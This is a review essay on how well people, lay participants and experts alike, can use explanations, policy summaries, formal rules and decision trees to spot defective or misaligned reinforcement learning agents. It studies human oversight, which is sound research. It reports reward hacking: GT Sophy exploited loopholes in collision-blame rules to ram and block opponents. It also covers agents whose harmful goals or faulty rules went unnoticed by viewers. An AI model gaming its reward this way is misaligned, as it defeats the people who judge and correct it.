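The researchers recruited 60 lay participants, about half of them undergraduates and the rest from the local community. Each person played the game for five minutes and watched one full game by each agent. The researchers said that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor, then asked which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, participants studied explanations of ten moments from each agent and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart of their total ticks and answered the original questions again. The explanations were generated counterfactuals for 30 participants and nearest neighbours for the other 30.

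| Explanation | Stage | Right agent | Wrong agent | Could not tell | Named the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals | Video only | 17 (57%) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated counterfactuals | After explanations | 27 (90%) | 2 | 1 | 18 (60%) |
| Nearest neighbours | Video only | 19 (63%) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | After explanations | 14 (47%) | 9 | 7 | 5 (17%) |

The generated pictures worked because the ship stayed in the same place in every one made for the flawed agent, whose choices did not depend on the ship's position. The nearest neighbours often contained distracting differences, such as an extra alien on the far side of the screen or a game that had just restarted. In one of the flawed agent's nearest-neighbour examples, the ship had also moved, which hid the defect.

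One passage in the paper describes both kinds of explanation as a significant improvement, but the table of answers shows that correct answers fell in the nearest-neighbour group. With only 30 people, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Wrong answers stayed at nine while the number of people who could not tell rose from two to seven, so these explanations may mainly have made people less sure.

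The video seems to have misled people about the defect. Of the 60 participants, 36 picked the right agent after watching. If those 36 had then guessed at random among the four objects, about nine would have named the ship, but none did. One participant wrongly blamed the barriers because they had more damage on the ship's side than on the aliens' side. That was a reasonable inference from behaviour, and instructors and pilots make the same kind of inference when they watch an agent.

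The 90% result comes from one pair of agents and one defect, so it is weak evidence of how many kinds of defect the method would expose. The task was also easier than real acceptance testing because participants knew that exactly one agent was faulty, and the form listed the possible faults. The researchers also doubled the usual value of a setting in the picture generator for the flawed agent so that its altered pictures would change visibly. A tester who does not know which agent is flawed could not adjust the setting for that agent alone.

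A hospital with a single agent has no sound twin to compare it with. When a person chooses between two options, the share of correct choices P relates to sensitivity by

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(P)$$

so 90% correct corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.8. Under the usual assumptions, an unbiased person with this sensitivity who judged agents one at a time would flag 82% of flawed agents and 18% of sound ones. That would still be useful, but it is a long way from certainty.

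### The effort of reading explanations

Participants in the Space Invaders study had only one kind of explanation to learn, but Anderson and colleagues tested what happens when people have more. Their 124 participants at Oregon State University included no computer science students and no one who had taken an AI course. In two-hour sessions, participants followed the agent's tank through 14 decisions about what to attack. They predicted each choice, then saw the result along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of facts, such as that it preferred to attack enemies and tried to maximise its score.

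Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). People also noticed different things depending on the aid. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps.

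The agent also had an accidental defect. During training it sometimes acted at random in order to explore, so it occasionally hit its own side and lost points. The random actions stopped when training ended, but the agent's estimates still included those losses. It therefore predicted heavy penalties for damage to friends even when it attacked an enemy. The defect did not show in its behaviour, because it attacked friends only when it had no other option. Only eight of the 124 participants showed that they understood the problem. All eight were among the roughly half of participants who had seen reward bars, so most people who saw the bars missed the problem.

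People who saw reward bars also reported significantly higher mental demand. For three of the 14 decisions, the group with both aids made the worst predictions and the group with no explanation made the best. One person without explanations correctly reasoned that the tank would attack the weakest enemy, while someone with both aids predicted wrongly after trying to weigh the tank's health and the other objects' loyalties and strength. Participants had up to eight minutes for each decision after the first. An air traffic controller has far less time than that, and a doctor on a ward round usually has less too.

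Explanations did not make the agent's stranger behavior predictable. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever there was another enemy to attack, even if a tank threatened a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city. People who had seen reward bars predicted these decisions better, probably because the bars showed clearly that destroying a fort was worth more. For two other decisions, no group did better than random guessing. There was no evidence that any group improved with practice.

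### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues showed every decision the agent made. Real agents make far too many decisions to show them all, and the choice of which to show can matter more than the accompanying explanation. Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, showed 133 lay participants clips of three agents playing Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. One agent had the normal reward function, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 extra points whenever a ghost caught it. Some participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and others saw random clips, which mostly show common situations. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips.

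People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy. Without saliency maps, they were also better at choosing the stronger of two agents. Adding the maps made no significant difference to either task, although it may have helped people describe the strategies in words. Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. One participant did not know whether an agent that looked all over the board was better or worse than one that concentrated on a small area. A clinician who learns that a sepsis agent gave weight to a patient's temperature would probably be similarly unsure whether that was good or bad.

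In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the maps with reward bars. They asked 127 lay participants which rewards highway-driving agents prioritized most, and asked 159 others the same about Ms. Pacman agents. The bars improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS clips improved it only in Ms. Pacman, and overall, combining the clips with the bars did no better than the bars alone.

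The combination did seem to help when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars were right about its preferences 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random moments, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% for random clips alone. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 33% of the time, and the clips alone may have misled people. A car has to change lanes often to go fast in traffic, so viewers could easily have thought the agent earned more for changing lanes than for speeding up.

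Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this task suited reward bars unusually well, because the bars nearly display the answer. Selecting the clips also required some knowledge of the agent. In Ms. Pacman, several actions duplicate others and always have low estimated returns, so subtracting the worst action's estimated return from the best action's would have made many ordinary moments look important. The researchers subtracted the second-best action's return instead. A domain expert who receives a finished summary would not know about this choice.

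Separate summaries can also make two different agents look alike. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, note that two agents will often rate the same states as important and act the same way in them, even if one agent is much worse overall, so they choose clips from moments when the two policies disagree. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that when several agents work together, a display of each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not match what they most often do as a team. For example, two robots might each fetch the red box more often than any other box, but never both on the same run.

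### Recognising an agent's goal

If people could tell from an explanation what an agent is trying to achieve, they could notice when its goal differs from the one its designers intended. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du et al., 2025) tested whether people can identify goals this way, using 100 lay participants and four Ms. Pacman agents. The agents' goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and then ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

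| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past situation | A video of what the agent did from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | A chart and description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing what it would do next | 28.7% | 3.50 |
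| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that cover the future did best, which makes sense because an agent's goal concerns the whole trajectory, and a single move to the left fits almost any goal. The forecast's modest success came mostly from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone, and about half the time they identified it correctly. For the other three goals, they were close to guessing.

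Even the videos often failed to reveal a harmful goal, which is when an overseer would most need them. When the agent was trying to lose a life, viewers identified its goal in 45 of 100 answers, but in 21 they said it was trying to survive. The researchers note that their agents sometimes played poorly even by their own standards, which may have made the goals harder to tell apart. Real agents make mistakes too, and a viewer who expects competent, sensible behaviour may read a harmful goal as clumsiness.

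People were also overconfident. With saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only 24% of those were correct. With the sentence about the next action, 21% of the very confident answers were correct. Confidence was clearly related to accuracy only for the videos. Each participant answered just four questions per explanation, and some found the instructions confusing, so clearer training might raise the scores. But in practice, an overseer who feels sure after reading an explanation is unlikely to ask for more training.

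### Judging whether an update helped

Experts often have to decide whether an agent is better after developers retrain it in response to their complaints. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this decision with 280 lay participants. An agent moved around a grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls, lava and wasted steps. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then picked a previously trained policy that agreed better with the corrections.

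One group received every update to the agent automatically. The others saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most. The researchers told them that an update could make the agent worse. In the group with automatic updates, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 test boards.

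When an update made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board they had corrected. The second group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people tending to assume that feedback always helps. Some of these people may also have judged the clip correctly, because an update can improve play on one board and harm it on average. The familiar board was better for judging that board alone. When the update was an improvement, 89.8% of choices were right for the board in question, compared with 77.7% among people who had seen the board with the largest difference.

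A clinician who complains about the agent's treatment of one patient and then checks the retrained agent on that patient can be misled in the same way. The agent may now treat that patient correctly and do worse with everyone else.

The successful method needs a score that measures what the user wants, because the program uses it to find the board with the largest difference. The researchers had such a score because they had told participants what each ball was worth. If the reward function is wrong, the program will look for the largest difference in the wrong score, and the clip meant to demonstrate an improvement may show a reward hack. Amitai and Amir's idea of picking moments at which two policies act differently avoids part of this difficulty, because a program can detect a different action without a measure of which one is better. The viewer, who may be an expert, then judges which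 is better.

### Detection, prediction and satisfaction

Experiments on explanations measure at least three things: detection (whether people notice that an agent is defective and, ideally, can say how), prediction (whether they can guess its next action), and satisfaction (whether they find the explanation clear or helpful). Success on one measure does not establish success on another. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should decide what an explanation is for and then measure what people do with it, since an explanation that helps a researcher find a bug may not help a user decide how far to trust the agent.

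Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that people who read the team's explanations in words predicted an agent's actions better than people who read other standard kinds of explanation, and also found the explanations more satisfying and useful. This does not mean that they would notice a defect, because a person can learn to predict an agent that reliably does the wrong thing. People also do not need to predict an agent's actions to notice a defect. Eighteen people worked out that the Space Invaders agent could not see its ship, but Olson and colleagues deliberately did not test whether they could predict its next move, because successful agents can play these games in ways that people find unintuitive.

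People's satisfaction with an explanation is the weakest guide to whether it helps them. All 60 Space Invaders participants said the explanations were useful, including the group whose accuracy fell. In the experiment on goals, people rated their understanding about the same with videos as with sentences about the next action, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Septon and colleagues' reward bars improved people's accuracy but did not make them clearly more confident or satisfied than clips did. In the study of updates, overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the familiar board were the most likely to say the explanation helped them see what their feedback had done, yet they accepted most of the harmful updates. A hospital that picks an explanation tool by asking its doctors which one they like could easily choose one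 that misleads them.

Most papers on explaining reinforcement learning do not study users. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 such papers, only 16 of which included a user study.

### The missing professionals

Domain experts hardly appear in this research. The best-known exception is PolicyExplainer, a program built for people who do not know reinforcement learning (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, *Why?*, 2021). Users can ask why an agent took an action, why it did not take another, and when it generally takes a given action. The program answers with a chart of the conditions that led to the choice, extracted from a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. In one demonstration, a robot that can carry two boxes always delivers them one at a time. A user who asks why it walked past the second box learns that it picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing, but not why training produced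 that rule.

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning found these charts much easier to understand than an existing system's written explanations, and some gave up on the written ones. Mishra and colleagues then worked for several weeks with three researchers who study HIV and vaccines. An agent used six measurements, such as the number of infected cells, to recommend either of two types of drug, both or neither for simulated HIV patients. A member of Mishra's team operated the program while the three researchers decided what to look at and commented.

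The three researchers liked the program. One said that the questions made them "think and check about the other possibilities". Another noticed that similar patients received the same drugs, and took this as a sign that the agent had learned properly. This is a sensible check, but a policy that gives all similar patients the same wrong drug would pass it. The sessions did not measure how well the researchers could detect defects, because nobody planted one or asked them to find one. Mishra and colleagues conclude that such explanations can increase experts' trust, but they did not test whether that trust depended on how good the policy was.

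Other studies recruited people with some of the relevant skills. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), pairs of experienced players tried to understand how a computer agent played the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers told them that the agent had flaws, but it was actually a human player, because the researchers could not find a good enough agent. Participants generally believed the story, and one suggested that the player "must have been programmed to spam". The study did not score participants' ability to find faults, but it suggests that experts can explain an agent's behavior plausibly while relying on a false premise.

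People with technical training have looked for faults more systematically. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), five of an agent's own developers and designers spent about four hours examining games it had lost. They concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and found that it had not learned some of the game's key constraints. *ASQ-IT* (2023) tested a program that lets users request clips matching a description. In its fault-finding study, all 13 participants had taken a course in AI or machine learning. They examined a car that drove normally until a particular event switched it to a different policy, such as being in a certain lane beside another car. In one version, described in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), the second policy tried to hit other cars. This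 kind of fault matters for oversight because a general summary could easily leave it out. But developers and people who have taken such a course know things about how agents fail that a nurse or pilot would not.

It is hard to predict how professionals would do. A lay participant who has played Space Invaders for five minutes has few standards to judge by, while a clinician may recognise a dangerous prescription without any explanation. But professionals may fill gaps in an explanation with their own reasoning. If a saliency map highlights a patient's blood pressure, a doctor can immediately think of a good medical reason for it, whether or not that reason played any part in the agent's calculation.

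The aids would also have to change. A generated picture of Space Invaders can contain a blurred alien or omit a bullet without causing much confusion. In a generated patient record, a small error could produce a combination of test results that no living person could have, and a doctor might reject the explanation or, worse, try to make sense of it. Real patient records avoid that problem, but two patients that the agent represents similarly may differ in many ways that matter to a doctor. The same weakness confused people in the nearest-neighbour group.

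Researchers already have most of what they need for a proper test, including simulated HIV patients from PolicyExplainer and from the work of Lage and colleagues. Developers could train several agents on these patients, hiding a measurement such as the immune response from some, giving others a faulty reward function, and leaving the rest intact. HIV clinicians could then judge each agent separately, with or without explanations, and say what, if anything, they thought was wrong with it. This would give hit and false alarm rates for professionals and show whether an explanation that reveals a blind spot also reveals a faulty reward function.

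## Checking formal rules and decision trees

Clips and explanations show overseers a sample of what an agent does, leaving them to infer the rest. Some researchers propose giving overseers the rule itself, either as a specification of what the agent must do or as a readable policy that sets out what it will do in every situation. A written rule also covers rare situations, so a controller could spot a dangerous instruction for thunderstorms without waiting for a thunderstorm.

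Under the proposal, software verifies that an agent obeys a rule, and a person validates the rule by judging whether an agent that obeys it would do what people need. Falcon, the air traffic agent that never broke the separation rule but failed on safety, would have passed verification against that rule. Validation would have prevented this failure only if an instructor had read the rule and noticed that it lets an agent make its corrections late.

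### A formula and a tree

Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are G ("globally"), for conditions that must hold throughout a period, and F ("finally"), for conditions that must hold at some point in it. Suppose a robot has 30 steps to fetch a flag and bring it home without coming within one square of an opponent. A designer writes

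$$\varphi = G_{[0,30]}(d>1)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,30]}(\text{flag})\;\wedge\;F_{[0,30]}(\text{home})$$

where d is the distance to the nearest opponent and ∧ means "and". In words, the robot always stays more than one square from every opponent, is at the flag at some point, and is at home at some point.

This sounds like a description of winning, but the robot starts at home, so it meets the last condition before it moves. It can walk to the flag, stay there and lose without breaking the rule. The designer should have written

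$$F_{[0,20]}\bigl(\text{flag}\wedge F_{[0,10]}(\text{home})\bigr)$$

for the last two conditions, which requires the robot to be home within ten steps of reaching the flag.

A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in an action. If the airport's agent from the earlier example used a tree, part of it might look like this:

- The aircraft is more than 40 miles out.
  - Two or more aircraft are waiting to land: send it on a loop.
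  - Otherwise: continue.
- The aircraft is 40 miles out or less.
  - The gap to the aircraft ahead is under 4 miles: slow it down.
  - Otherwise: continue.

A controller can see at once from the decision tree that the agent sends aircraft on loops only beyond 40 miles. Working this out from a radar screen could take many mornings. The tree doesn't show why the boundary is there, but the controller now knows to ask the developers about it.

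Most agents trained by reinforcement learning use neural networks, so developers often fit a tree to a record of the network's decisions, which produces only an approximate copy. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) did this in *ReShap* for agents that land a simulated spacecraft. One tree chose the same action as its agent in 78% of situations but earned only 46% of the agent's score, presumably because some of the disagreements came at important moments. An expert who checked that tree could object to mistakes the agent never makes and miss some that it does. The researchers tested the full trees but cut the printed versions to three levels to make them legible.

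Developers can avoid the copying problem by training a tree directly, but a tree that is easier to read may perform worse. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), each branch of a decision tree for a landing task ends in a small formula that controls the engines. The tree was easiest to read when each formula used one measurement, but its average score was then 190, just below the 200 that counts as a successful landing. The average rose to 258 with two measurements per formula and to 301 with all eight.

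The questions in a tree also have to mean something to the expert. The landing trees test speed and angle, but Qian and colleagues' trees for Ms. Pacman test whether "feature 13", one of 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, is at most 0.81. When the researchers had a language model put one decision into plain English, the explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold. They also asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pacman tree would choose, but a person can do this perfectly without learning anything about how the agent plays.

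A decision tree's size can also affect how easy it is to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites the argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to shrink trees, but says that only controlled user studies can establish whether this helps people understand them.

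### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Researchers often call such rules interpretable without checking whether people can use them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, mostly members of the public. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and verify systems. None took part as a domain expert. Each person judged 30 pairs of a game map and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win a game of capture the flag. For a specification φ and a trajectory τ, the definition of validity was

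$$\varphi\text{ is valid}\iff\text{every }\tau\text{ that satisfies }\varphi\text{ wins}$$

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They judged each one valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because a plan could satisfy it and still lose.

Participants answered 45% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The second comparison is a little harsh, because participants who recognised an invalid specification but chose the wrong reason got no credit, but checks this inaccurate are still a weak safeguard.

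Participants usually judged a specification valid, both when it was and when it allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In signal detection terms, the participants' criterion was positive, meaning they were reluctant to object. The physicians in the mock ward leaned slightly the other way, perhaps because an extreme dose is easier to notice than a missing condition.

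Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan is little evidence that a specification is valid, because by the definition above a single losing plan makes it invalid. Someone who checks the flawed formula for the flag robot by imagining a sensible robot will picture it coming home and approve the formula.

Participants preferred the English text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Accuracy also did not depend significantly on the length of the specifications, although all were short, with at most 49 symbols.

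People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the 13 familiar with the subject were very confident, about equally when they were right and when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right. An organisation that hires a specialist to check its specifications therefore cannot use the specialist's confidence to decide which answers to double-check.

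### Making people show their work

If people approve a specification because they have imagined only one plan, making them produce several might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this in a simpler game with 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. An agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent, and participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

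One group only judged whether ten specifications were valid. The other two also had to draw paths for the agent. To answer "valid", they had to draw three paths that obeyed the specification and won, and to answer "invalid", one that obeyed it and lost. In one of these two groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
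| Judge only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths took about twice as long and did not significantly improve accuracy. The groups had only 16 to 18 people each, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also excluded eight people they judged to have given up, so a typical member of the public might do worse.

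Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first experiment, but guessing would have scored 50% here. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, the first result is about 0.2 and the second about 0.3. Hurley and colleagues consider this accuracy unacceptable for most practical uses.

Affirmation bias was also less clear, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The bias may depend on the task, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. The drawings still suggest a similar mistake. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the conditions well enough to follow them but did not find the losing path that also obeyed them.

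One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught without breaking the specification, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Siu et al. and Hurley et al. both suggest that auditors and lawyers, whose work involves looking for ways around rules, might be better at this than experts in logic, but neither team tested the idea.

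### Trees, programs and text

The format of a rule made little difference to validation, but it can matter for an easier task. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 lay participants to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do next on a three-lane highway. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, then made a prediction after each of four short clips. They repeated the predictions with a description of the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a program of if-else statements. All four contained the same rules.

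The researchers measured the change in each person's predictions as

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here b and a mean before and after the description, δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was moderately confident (0.6) in a wrong answer before the description and very confident (0.8) in the right one after it gained 1.4 points.

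People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those who saw the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those who saw the plain paragraph. Compared with the simplified text, scores were also 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program. Yet people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program, and one person called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

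The pattern was different for people with little computing experience, a group that probably includes most nurses and pilots. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that these people predicted better from the simplified text than from the tree or the program. The 2024 version reports that their "relative" scores were better, which may mean only that the tree helped them less than it helped others. This weaker reading fits the overall result better, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience. If most of the others had predicted better from text, trees could hardly have done so much better overall.

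The tree was also unusually easy to read. It had three levels, and a person had written it, so it used questions people naturally ask about traffic. A tree learned through training may divide situations at less intuitive points.

Professionals may like decision trees for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, which is about operating heart-lung machines, participants preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals. According to the study, further research is needed to establish whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

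### Reading a rule and foreseeing its consequences

A person who predicts the car's next move has to follow one path through a tree, for one situation. A person who validates a rule has to consider everything that could happen under it. A tree with three levels has eight endings, so over 30 steps there are

$$8^{30}\approx 10^{27}$$

possible sequences of endings. Most of them could never occur, but the tree does not show which ones, because that depends on how traffic or patients respond to each action. This may be why trees helped people predict the car's behaviour but did not help them validate specifications.

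Research on a related language, linear temporal logic, suggests that people can read a rule correctly and still misjudge it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew the language. According to Siu and colleagues, participants tended to do well at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were also fairly good at judging whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, though they had more trouble when it did not. Judging a single sequence is much easier than judging every sequence a formula allows.

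Domain experts should be better than the public at foreseeing consequences in their own field, but their professional knowledge could also mislead them. Siu and colleagues cite experiments in which computer scientists who read formal rules about real things relied on what they knew of those things instead of on the rules. An air traffic controller who reads that two aircraft must stay five miles apart may assume that the agent will act early, because any competent colleague would.

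A computer could take over part of the search. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people the trajectories that only just satisfy a specification, since these are likely to include cases where the rule and its purpose come apart. For a rule that keeps two aircraft more than five miles apart for 30 minutes, the margin of a trajectory is

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 30}\,(s_t-5)$$

where s_t is the distance between the aircraft in miles after t minutes. The computer would look for trajectories in which ρ is positive but close to zero, and the expert would only have to say whether each one is acceptable, much as NATS instructors already do.

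However, the margin measures only what the rule mentions. In the earlier example, the agent turned an aircraft later than an instructor would accept, but the two aircraft still passed eight miles apart, a comfortable margin of three miles. A search for narrow margins would not flag that flight for the instructor to review.

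## Turning expert judgement into a reward function

An expert can often identify what a rule leaves out, which a search for narrow margins cannot do. For example, an instructor who objects to a late turn is applying a standard that developers could add to the reward function, so that the agent trains on it from the start. Developers can obtain such a standard in two main ways. They can show an expert the agent's behaviour, revise the reward function in response to the expert's objections, and train the agent again. Or they can repeatedly ask the expert to choose the better of two trajectories and have a program fit a reward function to the choices.

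### Teaching a racing agent to be fair

GT Sophy is an AI agent that races in Gran Turismo, a PlayStation driving game. In competitions, human referees called stewards watch replays and penalise unfair driving. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how developers tried to build the stewards' judgement into a reward function. Stewards' decisions depend on context, so the developers had no exact rule to copy. Their software could detect a collision but not who was to blame.

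The developers began by penalising the agent for every collision, then raced it against some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agent sometimes drove timidly, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached, because it lost points even when the other driver was at fault. To exaggerate the effect, the developers trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

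They then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, based on the data and conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, but each time the agent found a way to hit opponents without being at fault under the rules. Just over a week before its first public races, in July 2021, the agent raced Polyphony Digital's players again. It rammed cars out of its way and blocked those trying to pass. The feedback was that officials would disqualify it from the real event for poor sportsmanship.

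The players had recognised reward hacking from its effects. The problem would not have shown in the agent's score, because the rules did not penalise these collisions.

In the remaining week, the developers combined three penalties, which can be written as

$$\text{penalty}=c_1C+c_2R\,v^2+c_3U$$

C is 1 if the agent touches another car and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if it runs into the car in front, and v is the difference in speed. U is 1 for collisions that the agent probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight, and the developers used this term only for the Circuit de la Sarthe. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the size of each penalty. The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes because every collision now reduced the reward. The other two terms added further penalties for obvious faults. The second penalty, for example, is four times as large when v is 20 km/h as when it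 is 10 km/h.

In the July races, the agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers received one collision infraction. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that the humans won on points, 86 to 70, although an agent finished first in two of the three races. A difference of one infraction is too small to show that the agents drove less fairly than people. The result also reflects the developers' selection as well as the reward function, because they had tested the new agents and entered only the best. In the October rematch, an improved GT Sophy won 104 to 52.

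It may seem odd that penalising every collision no longer made the agent timid. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that fighting for a place gains the agent g points on average, and that the chance of a collision is p and its penalty c. The agent should fight only if

$$g>p\,c$$

If racing gains the agent 1 point and a collision loses it 5, it should hold back when it expects a collision 30% of the time but race when it expects one 10% of the time. A better driver has fewer collisions, so the same penalty discourages it less. The developers credit greater skill around other cars and better training opponents.

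They later trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents to test how the opponents affected learning. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions, because they had seen too little variety. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that a nearby car usually meant a collision, so they kept away from other cars and were not very competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on both score and collisions. When an expert complains that an agent is timid, the cause may therefore be its training opponents, and changing the reward function could be the wrong remedy.

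Sony AI describes more recent work in which a language model writes the reward function from an instruction such as "drive fast while staying on the track and avoiding collisions". Agents trained this way are competitive with GT Sophy. This could let a driver who can't program specify a reward. But the example asks the agent to avoid all collisions, which is where GT Sophy's developers started. They found it hard to express who was to blame for a collision, and the stewards could not give them a precise rule in words either.

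### Mistakes that specialists also make

GT Sophy's developers were specialists and still needed several attempts. The participants who trained an agent to stay fed in Booth and colleagues' grid game also knew reinforcement learning, though most were students and each had only an hour. Many of them wrote reward functions that failed to express the task and also overfitted, choosing a reward function that worked with one learning algorithm or setting but badly with others.

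The researchers first showed that this can happen by training agents with 5,196 different reward functions. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 made the ranking of the reward functions almost unrelated to the original one (a Kendall correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). With one of these reward functions, agents stayed fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps over the whole of training at a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps at 0.8.

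Among the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of the 15 tried a function that produced 138,092 fed steps with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that produced 1,031 with the same algorithm. The researchers did not run this test with the participants' own algorithms, so the 68% reflects how poorly the chosen functions transferred, and some of them may have suited the agents they were written for.

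Overfitting matters to a domain expert who has approved an agent's behaviour. If the developers later switch to a newer algorithm and keep the reward function, they may get a different policy, which the expert has not approved.

Even more participants, 83%, scored each situation separately, and only 30% said anything about how rewards add up. Mentioning it was no guarantee of success. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for it and 1 for being neither. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps from the water. The agent can eat only if it is not thirsty when it arrives, and the chance of that is

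$$0.9^9\approx 0.39$$

An agent that stays at the water collects 0.5 at almost every step. An agent that walks to the food usually gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back, for a reward of −0.05 per step. Staying at the water is therefore the best policy. When the food is only three steps away, the agent has a 73% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty, and the same reward function works.

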